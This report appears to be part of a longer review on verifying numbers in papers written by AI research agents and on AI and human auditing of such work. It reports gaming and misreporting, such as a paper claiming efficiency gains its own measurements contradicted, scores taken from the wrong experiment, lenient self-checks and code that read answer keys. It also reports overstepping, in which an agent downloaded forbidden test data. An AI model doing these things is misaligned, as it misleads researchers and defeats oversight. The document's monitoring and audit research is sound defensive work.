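### Storage, privacy and attention

Text takes up little space if the harness stores each message only once. Suppose a run has 200 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to the context. If the harness saves the full context at every step, it stores about 40 million tokens, or roughly 160 megabytes. If it saves each message once and lists which messages were in the context at each step, it needs about 1.6 megabytes.

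Data files take up more space than code. An agent that rewrites a two-gigabyte table 50 times would fill 100 gigabytes if the harness kept every version. Storing only hashes would take almost no space, but a hash can't restore a lost file. A reasonable compromise is to keep the raw data, every version of the code and any output that nobody could regenerate, such as a model's answers, and to save hashes for the rest.

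*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests full provenance for high-risk actions and summaries for low-risk ones. Yin and colleagues similarly propose lightweight identifiers and hashes for most artifacts and detailed records for selected claims. But someone has to decide in advance which steps are risky, and any rule for doing so would probably have classed the silent command that ruined the website task on Terminal-Bench as harmless. It therefore seems better to keep the full text of the trace and limit the structured records built from it.

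Complete logs can conflict with patient privacy. Any patient data that a script prints ends up in the trace, and nobody can remove it from an append-only log. The harness should therefore store the text separately, under restricted access, and put only its hash in the log. The hospital can then delete or withhold the text without breaking the log's hash chain. Yin and colleagues insist that the log entry itself must remain, because an auditor otherwise can't distinguish private evidence from missing evidence. Short values can be guessed from their hashes. For example, anyone can hash all 10,000 possible patient numbers and see which one matches, so the harness should add a secret random string to the value before hashing it.

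A detailed record doesn't require a verbose script, because the recorder can save far more than the script prints. Barnes advises that code should print only enough to make errors clear, because people overlook important messages in long output. Everything a script prints also takes up space in the agent's context.

An auditor can then query the record instead of reading it from start to finish. Souza and colleagues built an agent that turns plain-language questions into database queries. It gives the model a description of the fields and some typical values instead of the records themselves, so this works even when the database is too large for the model's context. Yin and colleagues suggest testing a log by trying typical audit questions on it before anyone needs the answers. For the blood pressure study, testers could ask which files depend on an outdated version of clean.py and which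 regressions the agent ran but left out of the report.

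## How can a reported number be traced to the run that produced it?

Suppose the harness has recorded the whole run behind the blood pressure report, which contains the false sentence "after adjusting for age, each visit lowered blood pressure by 1.9 points". The record includes the regression without age, which gave 1.9, and the one with age, which gave 0.8. But nothing links the sentence to either regression, so a reader has to work out which one it describes and then look up the result.

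### Actions and evidence

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that this kind of tracing is becoming the main burden of using research agents. An agent can write a report in minutes, but a careful reader needs much longer to find the evidence for each claim. The PROV standard and logs of tool use help people repeat a workflow, but they don't record which evidence supports each claim.

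One example comes from an outside evaluation of the first AI Scientist, a system from 2024. The agent was asked to reduce the computing resources needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. Its method raised accuracy but used more computing resources, and its paper still claimed improved training efficiency, with accuracy as the main evidence. The accuracy figures may all have matched the logs, but the paper was misleading because it didn't connect the efficiency claim to the resource measurements that contradicted it.

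Rasheed and colleagues want agents to build a searchable graph that links each claim to the evidence for and against it, and to check those links while writing. They propose four measures of how easily others can audit a report: provenance coverage, provenance soundness, contradiction transparency and audit effort. Because this is a perspective paper, they mostly argue for such a graph rather than show how well one would work.

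### Claims as part of the record

Yin and colleagues propose a format for such links. They treat a claim as an artifact with its own identifier, like a script or a data file. The claim's entry lists the evidence it relies on and can also contain a binding, which specifies the field the agent read, the value it found there and the comparison it made. A script, a model or a person then checks the claim and adds a verdict. For the false sentence, the entries could look like this:

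| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Result file | estimates.csv and its hash |
| Draft | report.pdf and its hash |
| Claim | "after adjusting for age, each visit lowered blood pressure by 1.9 points" |
| Binding | the coefficient for visits in estimates.csv |
| Verdict | unsupported: 1.9 in the claim, 0.8 in the file |

An auditor could then list every claim in the final report that lacks evidence or has a failed verdict, instead of reading thousands of logged events. If somebody discovers the faulty join a month later, they can add a new verdict to each affected claim and keep the earlier verdicts.

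The format records what supports a claim separately from what the claim was derived from. It is only a design, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out that nobody had implemented or evaluated the claim checker it describes. Its reliability also depends on who fills in the binding. An agent that confused the two regressions while writing may bind its sentence to the one without age. The file and the sentence would then both give 1.9, and a script that compares only the numbers would miss the error.

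### Links made during writing

A well-established way to link a reported number to its run is to have code insert the number into the document. Human authors have long done this with tools such as knitr and Quarto, which generate a document's numbers from the analysis code. In 2024, the data-to-paper system applied a similar idea to papers written by language models. Nguyen and Bagci (2026) write in *PaperAnchor* that data-to-paper links every result in the paper to the code that produced it, so that a human reader can trace it. They note that systems of this type restrict how freely an agent can write.

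Google's ScientistOne leaves the writing to the model but requires a source for every claim. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, describe a process that starts with an outline rather than a paper:

1. The model writes the outline and tags each factual claim with its source, such as a line in the experiment log, an entry in a score file or a reference.
2. Ordinary code checks that every source exists and that the main score is the one from the selected run.
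3. A model looks for contradictions, exaggerated claims and unfair comparisons, and a rewrite corrects or drops whatever failed. These checks repeat until the outline stops improving.
4. The model turns the outline into a paper, one section at a time.
5. A verifier compares each claim in the draft with its source again, because rewording can introduce new errors. A last pass rewrites or deletes the sentences that fail.

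The last pass also removes the tags from the text, so readers of the finished paper can't follow the links unless the developers also publish the tagged version.

In 15 papers by ScientistOne, the verifier found 639 numerical claims, and 627 of them (98%) matched the log line in their tag. Most of the other 12 failed to match because of mistakes by the verifier, which had, for example, treated the "80" in "80GB GPU" as a result. Meng and colleagues found two to four real errors among the 12.

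The test behind the 98% is fairly lenient. It accepts differences of up to 5%, so a reported 0.84 would pass if the logged value was 0.81. More importantly, it compares the number with a log line that the model itself chose. If the model had tagged the false sentence about blood pressure with the line from the regression without age, the sentence would have passed, because both numbers were 1.9.

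To check scores without relying on tags, Meng and colleagues also reran the code submitted with each paper and compared its score with the reported one. The scores matched in all 12 of the ScientistOne papers they could test this way. For four other systems, they matched in five to 11 of 12 papers. The comparison may favour ScientistOne, because its developers also designed the audit and adapted the other systems to the tasks. Some mismatches came from missing files or different settings rather than misreporting.

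Other mismatches were clearly real scores reported for the wrong experiment. One paper by AI Scientist-v2, a newer version of Sakana's system, reported a score of 25.39, but the code it presented as its solution scored 22.79. The higher score came from an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a method to see what that part contributes. The model that wrote the paper had received summaries from all four stages of the research and took the number from the wrong one. Four of the system's seven mismatches happened this way. Meng and colleagues call this cherry-picking, but one of the four papers reported a worse score than the true one, so at least some of these errors look like ordinary mix-ups.

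One of ScientistOne's papers described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" that used a language model to guide its search, but the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model. The reported score was correct, but it came from a method the paper did not describe.

### A recipe for each number

Nguyen and Bagci's system, PaperAnchor, goes further than a tag. Whenever the agent types a number, it must also write a recipe, which is a few lines of Python that calculate the unrounded value from the project's files, and a one-line description of what the recipe computes. The harness reruns the recipes after every edit. A number passes if it meets three conditions:

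- The recipe's result rounds to the number in the text.
- The recipe reads data files that already existed when the writing session began and haven't changed since.
- The recipe doesn't contain the number itself or do its own rounding.

If a number doesn't match the value its recipe gives, the agent immediately receives that value. For the false sentence, a recipe that reads the coefficient from the regression with age would return about 0.8, and the agent would have to explain or correct the 1.9.

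Nguyen and Bagci tested this on a random sample of 300 numbers that Claude models had added or changed while revising papers. Two independent AI audits agreed that 13 of the numbers were wrong. Rerunning the recipes caught 12 of these, while a method that looked for matching stored values caught one. The agents had calculated many new results from raw data, so the correct values were often not stored anywhere. Rerunning the recipes also raised false alarms for 24 of 193 correct numbers.

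In another test, they planted 138 errors in 24 papers and had an agent revise each paper. Without a check, an average of 3.1 errors per paper remained, and 3.0 remained when the agent could run the check but didn't have to. When the harness ran the check after every edit, none remained, even if the agent was told not to weaken the paper's headline results. The conditions were favourable because every planted error concerned a number that already had a correct recipe. Requiring recipes also made the agent write less, adding 10 to 13 new numbers per paper compared with about 31 without the requirement.

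A wrong recipe can confirm a wrong number. In one paper, an agent reported 14 data series, and its recipe counted 14 entries. Two were variants of other series, so the right number was 12. Similarly, an agent that confuses the two regressions could write a recipe for the one without age, and 1.9 would pass the check. But the recipe's description might then read "effect of visits, not adjusted for age", which contradicts the sentence containing 1.9. A colleague could notice this without opening the log.

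### Finding the source afterwards

Most papers by agents come without tags or recipes, so an auditor has only the text and the project folder. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested whether searching the folder for a reported value would catch unsupported numbers, using the numbers they had labelled by hand from *Into the Unknown*. The search accepted 95% of the unsupported numbers in one sample and 87% in the other, because most of them were misattributed, so they appeared somewhere in the files.

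Their checker also tests whether the value belongs to the result that the paper describes, using fixed rules and no language model. Suppose a table in the blood pressure report gives the number 0.84 in the row "visits" and the column "coefficient adjusted for age", under the caption "regression of blood pressure". This context has seven words, leaving out "for" and "of". The agent also ran another experiment in the same project, in which former smokers made 0.84 times as many visits as other patients.

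The checker first collects every stored value that rounds to 0.84. It searches only result files, such as tables and logs, because a number in the agent's own notes doesn't show that a run produced it. Here it finds 0.8417 in regression_adjusted.csv and 0.8389 in smoking_visits.csv.

It then compares the words around the number in the report with the words that label each stored value, which come from the file name, row and column. The score is

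shared words / √(distinct words in both × words in the report's context).

| File | Words that label the value | Shared words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| regression_adjusted.csv | regression, adjusted, visits, coefficient | 4 | 4 / √(7 × 7) = 0.57 |
| smoking_visits.csv | smoking, visits, former, smokers, ratio | 1 | 1 / √(11 × 7) = 0.11 |

The minimum score is 0.12, so only the value from the regression qualifies.

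A high score can still be a coincidence if the folder contains many similar results. The checker therefore repeats the search with ten decoys, which are wrong values close to the real one, and keeps the context the same. For 0.84, the decoys run from 0.74 to 0.94 in steps of 0.02, leaving out 0.84 itself. The checker certifies 0.84 only if every decoy scores below 0.57. If the folder held coefficients from 20 versions of the adjusted regression, 0.82 or 0.86 might fit the context equally well, and the checker would then not certify 0.84.

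Suppose that the regression had given 0.79 and the agent had copied 0.84 from the smoking experiment by mistake. A plain search would still find 0.84, but the checker would not certify it because the only match has a score of 0.11. Similarly, an agent reported a result of 0.1000 in a real paper. The value occurred 24 times in its files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11.

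Word overlap works less well when two experiments have similar names. A file called regression_unadjusted.csv would share three words with the table in the report and score 0.40. If the agent took the 1.9 from that file, the checker would probably certify the number, even though it should catch this kind of error.

Such mistakes were uncommon in the labelled sample. The checker certified 85 of the 211 results, and the annotators had traced 78 of those 85 (92%; 95% confidence interval 84% to 97%) to the right source. Alfaqeeh and colleagues set the thresholds before they labelled any numbers, so they could not have tuned them to get this result.

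Nearly all of this accuracy comes from comparing contexts. Without the decoys, the checker would have been right just as often on the labelled numbers and would have certified more of them. But it would also have certified 19% of the numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had deliberately altered, compared with 1.3% with the decoys. The decoys therefore mainly protect against invented numbers, which were rare in this sample but could be more common elsewhere.

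### Why "not verified" does not mean "false"

The checker certified only about 23% of the results, after correction for how Alfaqeeh and colleagues drew the sample. The annotators traced 80 of the 126 uncertified results to the right source, so most of the 126 were not false.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 correct numbers that the checker had failed to certify. For 13 of them, the checker found the right source but scored the match slightly too low, typically because the sentence reported several numbers. Another six came from dense tables of similar results, where the decoys matched equally well. For the remaining 18, a different entry scored higher than the right one. So whether the checker certifies a correct number depends heavily on how the agent words its sentences and names its files.

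In the labelled sample, 37% of the uncertified numbers lacked support, compared with 8% of the certified ones. An auditor with limited time should therefore start with the uncertified numbers, without assuming that they are wrong.

A language model can help separate traceable numbers from unsupported ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the text around each number and the three best matches from the files. It recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, far more than the checker did. But it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven. On the part of the sample they had not used for tuning, the two methods agreed on 52 numbers, 51 of which were traceable.

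The checker confirmed only 14% of the numbers in papers by Claude Opus 5.5, but this is also a lower limit on the share that can be traced, not a measure of errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues read 14 of the unconfirmed numbers. Some were traceable but appeared in sentences crowded with other numbers. The model had calculated others while writing and never saved them. No later search can find a source for those, which is a good reason to require a recipe when the number is written.

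### Traceable numbers from bad experiments

Agents can link reported numbers to output files on a large scale. In the project behind the preprint *A Society of AI Scientists* (November 2026), agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, reports that the agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,050 per study, to the output files behind them. In audits, agents recalculated headline findings from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested.

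Some of the experiments were still faulty. One agent reported an accuracy of 91.7%, then discovered that the test answers had leaked into its experiment. Without the leak, the accuracy was 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant, and the agent withdrew the study. In another case, agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which a service returns when it receives too many requests, and presented them as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A correct link from that plot to its output file would have led to real data, but the data measured rate-limit errors rather than self-improvement.

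The t-value of 2.05 from the faulty join would also pass every check. If analysis.csv existed before the writing session, even a recipe that reruns the regression on that file would return 2.05.

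## Can other AI systems do the auditing?

To catch the faulty join, someone has to count the rows in analysis.csv and ask why there are 1,300 for 1,000 patients. A second AI agent could do that in minutes, and it can read far more of a trace than a person would. How well such agents audit depends heavily on what they are given and whether they can run code.

### Finding false claims in a trace

The audit agents in *DiscoveryAgent*, a framework for scientific agents, read the research agents' checkpoints, code and logs but take no part in the research. A scientist can ask them which evidence supports a claim or have them reproduce a result.

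The developers tested the audit agents on projects in which three AI systems had built programs to classify variable stars, whose brightness changes over time. They took 50 claims from each system's final report and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. The auditor had to identify the altered claims and cite evidence against them. They repeated the test with five different selections of claims to alter.

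The F1 score used to grade the audits combines recall, the share of altered claims that the auditor flags, with precision, the share of flagged claims that are altered.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 25 of 50 claims have been altered, an auditor that flags 25 claims, 24 of them altered, has a precision and recall of 96% and an F1 of 0.96. An auditor that flags all 50 has a recall of 100% but a precision of only 50%, so its F1 is 0.67.

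GPT-5.6 Sol achieved an F1 of 0.965 when it audited with DiscoveryAgent's trace as evidence. With only the report, its F1 fell to 0.268, far below the score for flagging every claim. In a single audit, an F1 that low means the auditor found at most seven of the 25 altered claims. An inflated accuracy figure usually looks as plausible as the true one, so a reader without the trace has little basis for telling them apart.

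Auditors also missed errors when they had a complete trace. Scores were lower on the traces of the other two systems, an AI scientist called Kosmos and a general coding agent, and they fell further for smaller auditing models. One altered Kosmos report gave the coverage in one of the survey's colour bands as 58.7% instead of 44.3%, and only three of six auditors caught the error. The correct figure was in the trace, but the dataset summary only pointed to another output that contained it.

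DiscoveryAgent's developers designed both the test and the best-scoring trace, and the three systems had made different claims, some perhaps easier to check than others. That trace's advantage remained after the developers accounted for the type and difficulty of the alterations. A more important limit is that every altered claim contradicted the record, while the t-value of 2.05 from the faulty join agrees with it. A near-perfect score therefore doesn't show whether an auditor would catch the faulty t-value.

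### Eight reviewers and a download of test data

In a second experiment, eight people each had an hour to find errors that the developers had inserted into a paper about another DiscoveryAgent project. Four of them received the paper and the code. The other four also received the checkpoints and an audit agent to question. People with the audit agent found an average of 3.50 inserted errors each, and people without it found 0.25.

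That is a ratio of 14 to one, but the 0.25 reflects a single error that one of four people found. If that group had found one more, the ratio would have been seven to one. The people with the audit agent also had the checkpoints, which alone might have helped them do better than the group with only the code. Of the 33 findings from people with the audit agent, 14 matched an inserted error, compared with one of 21 from the others. The remaining findings may include real errors that nobody planted.

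The audit agent also made mistakes. It told one participant that a statistic was inconsistent, then withdrew the objection when the participant pointed to a figure that supported the paper. The participant was able to correct the agent because they knew enough to dispute its objection.

An audit agent also found a real problem in the same project. The research agent was building a model to predict how mutations affect proteins, and its instructions prohibited downloading the test data, the measurements reserved for the final evaluation. The audit agent noticed that the model used stored predictions, traced them to a download of the test data, and identified the round when the download occurred.

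Because the audit agent had shown how far back to go, the developers could restore the checkpoint from the end of round 5 and resume at round 6. Before resuming, they blocked the relevant web addresses and isolated the system files, since the agent might otherwise have downloaded the test data again. Later audits found no further access to it.

### Errors planted in papers

Evidence of progress comes from economics. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's project had generated 1,000 papers on the effects of policies such as taxes and subsidies, too many for experts to review, so they needed automated auditors. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026), they drew up a codebook of research errors, called CRED, and measured how many known errors AI models could detect.

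Early reasoning models, released about 18 months before the study, found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026, the best models found five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest price for finding half of the errors also fell by a factor of about 90 in a year.

The 99% recall applies to papers with a single error. Recall fell when a paper contained more than one, as bad papers usually do. The models' confidence scores were too unreliable to show which papers a person could safely skip. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision on an older model, Codex 5.5, so there is no precision figure to match the 99% recall.

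Without that figure, it isn't clear how much work the auditor would save. Suppose an auditor catches 96% of false claims and wrongly flags 4% of true ones. If half of the claims are false, as in the DiscoveryAgent test, 96% of its flags are right. But if only 50 of 1,000 claims are false, it flags 48 of those and 38 true ones, so only 56% of its flags are right. Somebody then has to check 86 claims to find the 48 false ones.

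False alarms are also difficult to count. For *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) read every flag an AI auditor had raised on supposedly clean reports and datasets. Some flags pointed to real defects that Dong had accidentally introduced while building the test. Counting these as false alarms would have made the auditor look worse than it was.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested several AI review systems on 100 errors planted in ten papers and found that all of them struggled with omissions. In the DiscoveryAgent experiment, someone removed a warning from the coding agent's report that the same data had been used both to choose the model and to evaluate it, and all three auditors missed the omission. A missing caveat is harder to spot than a false number, which can contradict something else in the report. Both tests used planted errors, which may differ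 from natural ones.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* also notes that nobody knows how often each kind of error occurs in real papers, so a benchmark can't weight them properly. It cites a University of Chicago study that also planted errors, in which the best system found 71.6% of them. The gap between 71.6% and 99% may reflect the choice of errors as much as the models. CRED's recall likewise covers only the kinds of error in its codebook.

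An AI auditor with many flaws could still be better than the review that most papers would get. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), human reviewers miss most inserted errors, agree with one another only weakly and improve little with training. They also can't keep up with the number of papers. Human reviewers read only 33 of the 86 papers generated with one system, ScientistTwo.

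### Monitoring a run in progress

Auditing a finished paper comes too late to save the run. Zhao and colleagues tested whether a model could warn of failure while an agent was still working, using the Terminal-Bench runs in which they had marked the point of no recovery. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginning of a run without knowing how it ended and judged whether the run had already passed that point. The test used 2,659 excerpts from 300 failed and 300 successful runs.

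The monitor recognised 18.2% of the excerpts that had passed the point of no recovery when it was given only the task's name, and 28.8% when it was given the task's main requirements. Its alarms were correct 82% of the time, but they came too late. The median warning time before the point of no recovery was zero steps, and the monitor flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before that point.

The requirements helped most with errors that look normal unless the reader knows the task. Recall for ignored requirements rose from 3% to 22%, and for false premises from 15% to 32%. Obstacles in the environment, such as a missing program, usually show up in the agent's behaviour anyway, so recall for those rose only from 38% to 42%.

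The monitor raised false alarms on only 2% to 3% of early excerpts from successful runs. But a harness would have to consult the monitor many times during a run. If it did so 20 times and the errors were independent, about 40% of successful runs would trigger at least one false alarm. The real share would be lower, because the monitor's repeated judgments of the same run tend to agree.

These results look incompatible with 99% recall on economics papers, but the tests differ in almost every respect.

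| Test | What the auditor receives | What it must decide | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered claims | report and organised trace | which claims are false | GPT-5.6 Sol | F1 0.965 |
| Altered claims, no trace | report | which claims are false | GPT-5.6 Sol | F1 0.268 |
| Economics papers | finished paper with one known error | what is wrong | Codex 5.6 Sol | recall 99% |
| Live monitor | steps so far and task name | whether the run is past recovery | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | recall 18.2% |
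| Live monitor with requirements | the same plus main requirements | whether the run is past recovery | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | recall 28.8% |

Live monitoring is the hardest of these tasks because whether a run can still recover depends on what the agent does next. An altered claim, by contrast, is already false when the auditor reads it. Most successful runs also contained errors, so a monitor that spots an error still has to guess whether the agent will fix it. An error may also leave no visible evidence at first. In the failed website task, the agent was in the wrong folder from step 2, but no error message appeared until step 23.

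The monitor was also an older model than the other two auditors, and it watched agents from 2025. A newer monitor would probably do better, but it would still have little time to act. In the median failed run, there was only one step between the decisive error and the point where the run could no longer recover. For the blood pressure study, an assertion that counts the rows after join.py is therefore a safer choice than a model that monitors the run for errors.

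### A different judge, a different verdict

An AI auditor's verdict also depends on which model is used. GPT-6 Astra, the official judge of the papers in *Into the Unknown*, had also written some of them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers by the same criteria. Opus 5.5 passed 12 of them, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. The two models disagreed on eight papers, of which Opus 5.5 passed seven.

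If judges favoured their own company's agents, GPT-6 Astra should be relatively lenient towards OpenAI's papers and Opus 5.5 towards Anthropic's.

| Developer of the agent | Papers | Integrity items failed by GPT-6 Astra | Integrity items failed by Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Open-weight developers | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Alfaqeeh and colleagues could neither confirm nor rule out favouritism. The judges differed most on Anthropic's papers, which is consistent with favouritism, but the pattern isn't statistically significant, and GPT-6 Astra was the stricter judge even of OpenAI's papers. The two judges also ran in different harnesses with different access to files. Both judges ranked the three groups in the same order, so the ranking seems more reliable than any pass rate.

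Running the same judge several times mainly removes random variation. Lee and colleagues had each judge grade 52 papers four times. GPT-6 Astra reached the same integrity verdict all four times for 86.5% of the papers, and Opus 5.5 did so for 69.2%. Opus 5.5 was more consistent on individual items, but a paper has to pass every item, so a change in one can reverse the verdict.

An AI judge can grade consistently and still be wrong. Lee and colleagues also asked scientists who had read some of the papers to name major weaknesses. The grading criteria covered 94% of the 133 weaknesses they named, and the judge agreed with the scientists on 83% of those. For 73 criticisms about scientific quality and impact, the figures were 75% and 64%. An AI judge therefore seems more useful for checking specific requirements than for deciding whether a paper is good.

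### Agents that check their own work

The cheapest option is to have the agent audit its own work, but agents tend to be too lenient with themselves. Lee and colleagues found lenient self-checking in 58 of the 64 runs whose traces they read. They counted an agent as lenient if it treated a narrow check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. One example is the checker that printed "41/41" while four experiments were missing. Agents could end their runs by declaring their submissions complete, but the judge found only one of the 135 submissions complete.

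The category is broad, and the people who assigned it were looking for reasons the runs had failed. Agents can also correct themselves. In the project with 936 AI-run studies, Maier reports that 20 of the first laboratory's 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in total. The agent that withdrew its study because of leaked test answers began checking it less than two minutes after another agent warned of similar flaws. Self-checking may therefore fail partly because nothing prompts the agent to look in the right place.

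Dong's study compares an outside auditor with a model that reviews its own code. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote code for steps of scientific problems, and each auditor read every piece eight times. GPT-5.6 Terra, from a different company, flagged 73% of the defective pieces and 36% of the correct ones. Haiku 4.5, reviewing its own code, flagged about 26% of the defective pieces and 18% of the correct ones, so its flags were weak evidence of a defect. The gap between the two fits the idea that a model overlooks its own mistakes, but Terra may be the better auditor in general, and the two models ran with different settings.

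Using a different company's model doesn't guarantee independence either. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a method for economic theory in which one AI model tries to refute another's proofs, and warns that an error shared by both will go undetected. A verifier's failure to refute a claim doesn't confirm it. If both models treat a table of visit counts as always having one row per patient, the second will approve a join.py that the first wrote on that assumption.

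### Reading the paper and running the code

The 936 studies provide a large test of AI peer review, because the agents reviewed one another and founded a journal. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. According to Maier, referees who read only the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The corrected papers disclosed the limitation, but the referees couldn't distinguish a disclosed weakness from a hidden one, so their objection was almost no help in determining whether the problem had been fixed.

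When the AI referees ran out of credit, the journal's editor, also an agent, read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes it found a serious mismatch in each between the paper's claims and what the code did. One program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. One prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover. One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. A referee who read only the papers would have been unlikely to find any of these problems.

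Running code can also show which criticisms matter. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major, only 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion. So did 24 of the 120 minor ones, which an author who trusted the labels might have ignored.

Maier concludes that the agents reliably checked numbers against outputs and code against claims, but were much less reliable at judging what the numbers meant. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant result, 68% presented this as proof that there was no effect. In the blood pressure study, an auditor could correctly replace the false p-value of 0.04 with 0.07 and then wrongly conclude that follow-up visits make no difference.

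Simple programs and AI auditors catch different errors. CrossAudit, the system in Dong's study, first runs fixed checks and then has a model from another company read the work. In one test, the checks compared each reported number with its source and caught all 49 cases where the report, the results file and the log disagreed. They caught none of the 25 results that were wrong in the same way in all three places. The model flagged 23 of those, 21 for a sound reason.

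In another test, Dong planted faults in 140 datasets. A program based on the data's documentation flagged 92 and the model flagged 65. Together they flagged 112, so each found faults the other missed. The model also flagged 2.9% of the clean datasets.

### Setting up an auditor

To audit the blood pressure study, the researcher could use a model from a different developer, since one from the same family would be less independent. Maier reports that agents from the same model families shared blind spots, and about two thirds of the agents in the 936 studies ran on Claude models. The researcher could also start the auditor in a fresh context, without the first agent's summary. If the auditor reads the false claim that "each patient appears once" before it opens the data, it may repeat the error.

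The auditor also needs the researcher's original instruction and the requirements for each file. It shouldn't get these from the agent it is auditing, which may have left some out. Dong's work shows how much the wording of the task can matter. When the auditor of the scientific code received the whole problem as the task, it flagged 68.7% of the correct pieces, partly because one step didn't solve the entire problem. After Dong rewrote the task to focus on the step, the auditor flagged 36.0% of the correct pieces, but recall also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%.

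Some requirements exist only in the researcher's head. In Dong's test on general-purpose code, the auditor missed many defects where the instructions didn't specify the right behaviour. If nobody has written down whether a phone appointment counts as a visit, an auditor can point out the ambiguity but can't know which answer is wrong.

The trace should let the auditor go straight from a claim to its evidence. For the coefficient in report.pdf, the entry should list the version of regress.py that produced it, the analysis.csv that the script read and any earlier regressions. The missed Kosmos figure shows that even one extra link between summary and evidence can hide an error.

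Finally, the auditor needs permission to run code, preferably on a sandboxed copy of the project so that it can't alter the evidence. It also needs the material to run, and Ding and colleagues warn that independent re-execution is impossible where developers don't release seeds and traces. With the copy and the researcher's requirements, the auditor could start by counting the rows and distinct patient numbers in analysis.csv. It would find 1,300 rows but only 1,000 distinct patient numbers, correct the join, rerun the regression and find that the t-value falls from 2.05 to 1.80.

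## What must people check, and what do they answer for?

The researcher in the blood pressure study will sign the paper even though an agent wrote the scripts. There are three ways to supervise that agent, and they differ in when the researcher makes decisions.

| Arrangement | When the researcher decides | Works best for | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | before each command or edit | actions that nobody can undo | constant interruptions, and approval turns into a habit |
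| Decide between stages | for example after cleaning, before the regression and before the report | choices that need subject knowledge | the agent waits, and an error can survive until the next stop |
| Audit afterwards | when the run is over | work that is cheap to repeat and has an independent test | the researcher already knows the result |

### Approving every action

Suppose the harness requires a researcher to approve each of 100 steps. Reading every request carefully, at three minutes each, would take five hours. If the agent gets 99 of the steps right, a researcher who approves everything unread will also be right 99 times. Careful reading almost never finds an error, so people stop doing it.

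The approval request also comes too early to reveal many errors. When the prompt to run join.py appears, the 1,300 rows don't exist yet. To catch the error, the researcher would have to notice in the code that the table of counts still contains a clinic column. The next request, to run regress.py, looks harmless because that script contains no errors.

Software companies have already run into the limits of human review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 to double output with AI. The measure of output was merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have been added to the product. Output per developer had nearly doubled by April 2026, when about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

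Each reviewer then handled about twice as many pull requests, and the added ones tended to be larger. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review. The people who still reviewed increasingly approved changes without commenting. These reviewers were judging finished changes, so people who approve single commands would probably fall into this habit even faster.

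Code quality didn't visibly suffer, since developers reversed or repaired merged changes about as often as before. The missing comments may not have mattered much, or the automated reviewers may have made up for them. But an unchanged repair rate would be much less reassuring in research, because a software company often learns of a mistake when its product breaks, while a faulty join can produce a wrong published coefficient without any visible failure.

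Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found a similar decline in leading open-source AI projects, where human review comments per line fell as code output rose. The rate was far lower still for accounts that run fleets of automated agents. The researchers expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers long before AI writes anything experts can't understand.

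Approval works better when the agent rarely has to ask for it. An agent could work freely in a sandbox and ask only before it sends a message or changes an outside database, since restoring a checkpoint can't undo those actions. The researcher may then see three requests in a run and can read each one.

### Auditing after an autonomous run

Some work needs no supervision. *DiscoveryAgent* built a classifier for variable stars without a scientist involved. The classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on each type of star) was 86.2%, compared with 83.6% for a model that used expert-designed features. The developers had withheld the test stars, so they could measure the classifier's accuracy without following how the agent had built it. A failed run would have wasted little except computing time.

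The blood pressure study has no withheld answer, so the researcher has to judge the agent's choices from a finished report, when it is harder to judge them fairly. Suppose the agent excluded patients over 85 and found a significant effect that disappears when they are included. A researcher deciding whether to include these patients before the regression was run would have done so on medical grounds. Once theresul​ts are in, the researcher knows which decision gives a publishable paper, and even an honest person will find the arguments for that decision more convincing.

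That seems a more serious problem than the wasted computing time. A faulty join found at the end can be repaired in minutes, and the correct number of rows doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Exclusions often have no equally clear answer, so when they are decided affects how much readers can trust them.

### Deciding between stages

*DiscoveryAgent* can also pause between rounds of research. It proposes hypotheses for the next round, and a scientist selects, edits or replaces one, after questioning an audit agent if necessary. The research agents then carry out the round on their own. The developers wanted to avoid turn-by-turn supervision, where the scientist has to break a long project into small tasks, but they also didn't want the scientist to see only the final report.

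In one protein project, models had to predict the effects of unseen mutations in 217 datasets, with and without a scientist steering. They were scored on the correlation between the predicted and measured rankings, which is 1 if the order is identical and about 0 if there is no relationship. The median correlation was 0.551 with a scientist steering and 0.531 without, and the steered model did better on 134 of the 217 datasets.

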